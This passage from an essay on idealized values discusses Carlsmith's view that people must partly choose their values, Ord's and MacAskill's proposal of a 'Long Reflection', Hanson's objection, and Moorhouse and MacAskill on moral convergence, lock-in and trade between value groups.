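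One commenter objected that people can't choose their advisers from a point outside all influence. Different ghosts would lead Carlsmith to different decisions, and so would different ways of consulting them. The model supports this objection, because a decision is itself a reflection step and so depends on the person's current state and any chance events. The person evenly torn between loyalty and honesty, for example, needs something to break the tie when she "decides". Carlsmith answers that taking responsibility still changes her situation, because she no longer assumes that some group of ghosts has already defined the right answer. That seems correct, but it changes her attitude to the result without making the result less accidental.

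Another commenter suggested the more cautious view that idealisation is only a placeholder until people understand what morality is. Someone who takes this view can make the decisions she has to make now and avoid those that would prevent her from reconsidering.

### A long reflection by a whole society

That caution matters most for irreversible decisions that affect everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then enter a "Long Reflection", a period to work out what kind of future would be best before making irrevocable changes. William MacAskill defends a similar ideal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He doubts that people will fully achieve it, and suggests aiming for a society that explores many moral views and lets the better ones win out over time.

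Carlsmith's position doesn't rule this out. People who must eventually create some of their values can still want to know more first. But they couldn't expect the long reflection to find an answer that was already there, and they would still have to choose at the end.

Weighing the time reflection takes against its benefits favours a very long wait. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A thousand years of reflection would use only a millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it made the remaining future even slightly more than a millionth better. The same reasoning could justify the next thousand years, and the thousand after that. The woman making her will reached a point where another hour wasn't worth it, but a society with so much at stake and so much time might not reach that point for ages.

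The economist Robin Hanson objected to the idea in 2021. He argued that humanity would need a powerful central authority to stop anyone from making large changes for so long, and that people might never regain the freedom to change. MacAskill himself describes a "lock-in paradox," in which a society may have to make some institutions and ideas permanent, and so closed to reconsideration, to keep its other values open to revision.

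People also might not agree in the end. In "Convergence and Compromise" (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against expecting most people to converge on the right moral views and act on them. People might find out what is best and still not care enough to do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill see even less reason to expect agreement if there is no moral truth independent of people's attitudes. In "Persistent Path-Dependence" (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could make the effects of early decisions last for an extremely long time, for example by enforcing an institution's rules long after its founders have died.

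Moorhouse and MacAskill place some hope in trade between groups with different values. Each group could get much of what it wants most, although the gains could disappear if some groups made threats. Groups can make such a trade without finishing their reflection, but the terms depend on how much power each has when the bargaining starts. A commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* warns that even the early steps of a group's attempt to improve itself can change who holds that power.
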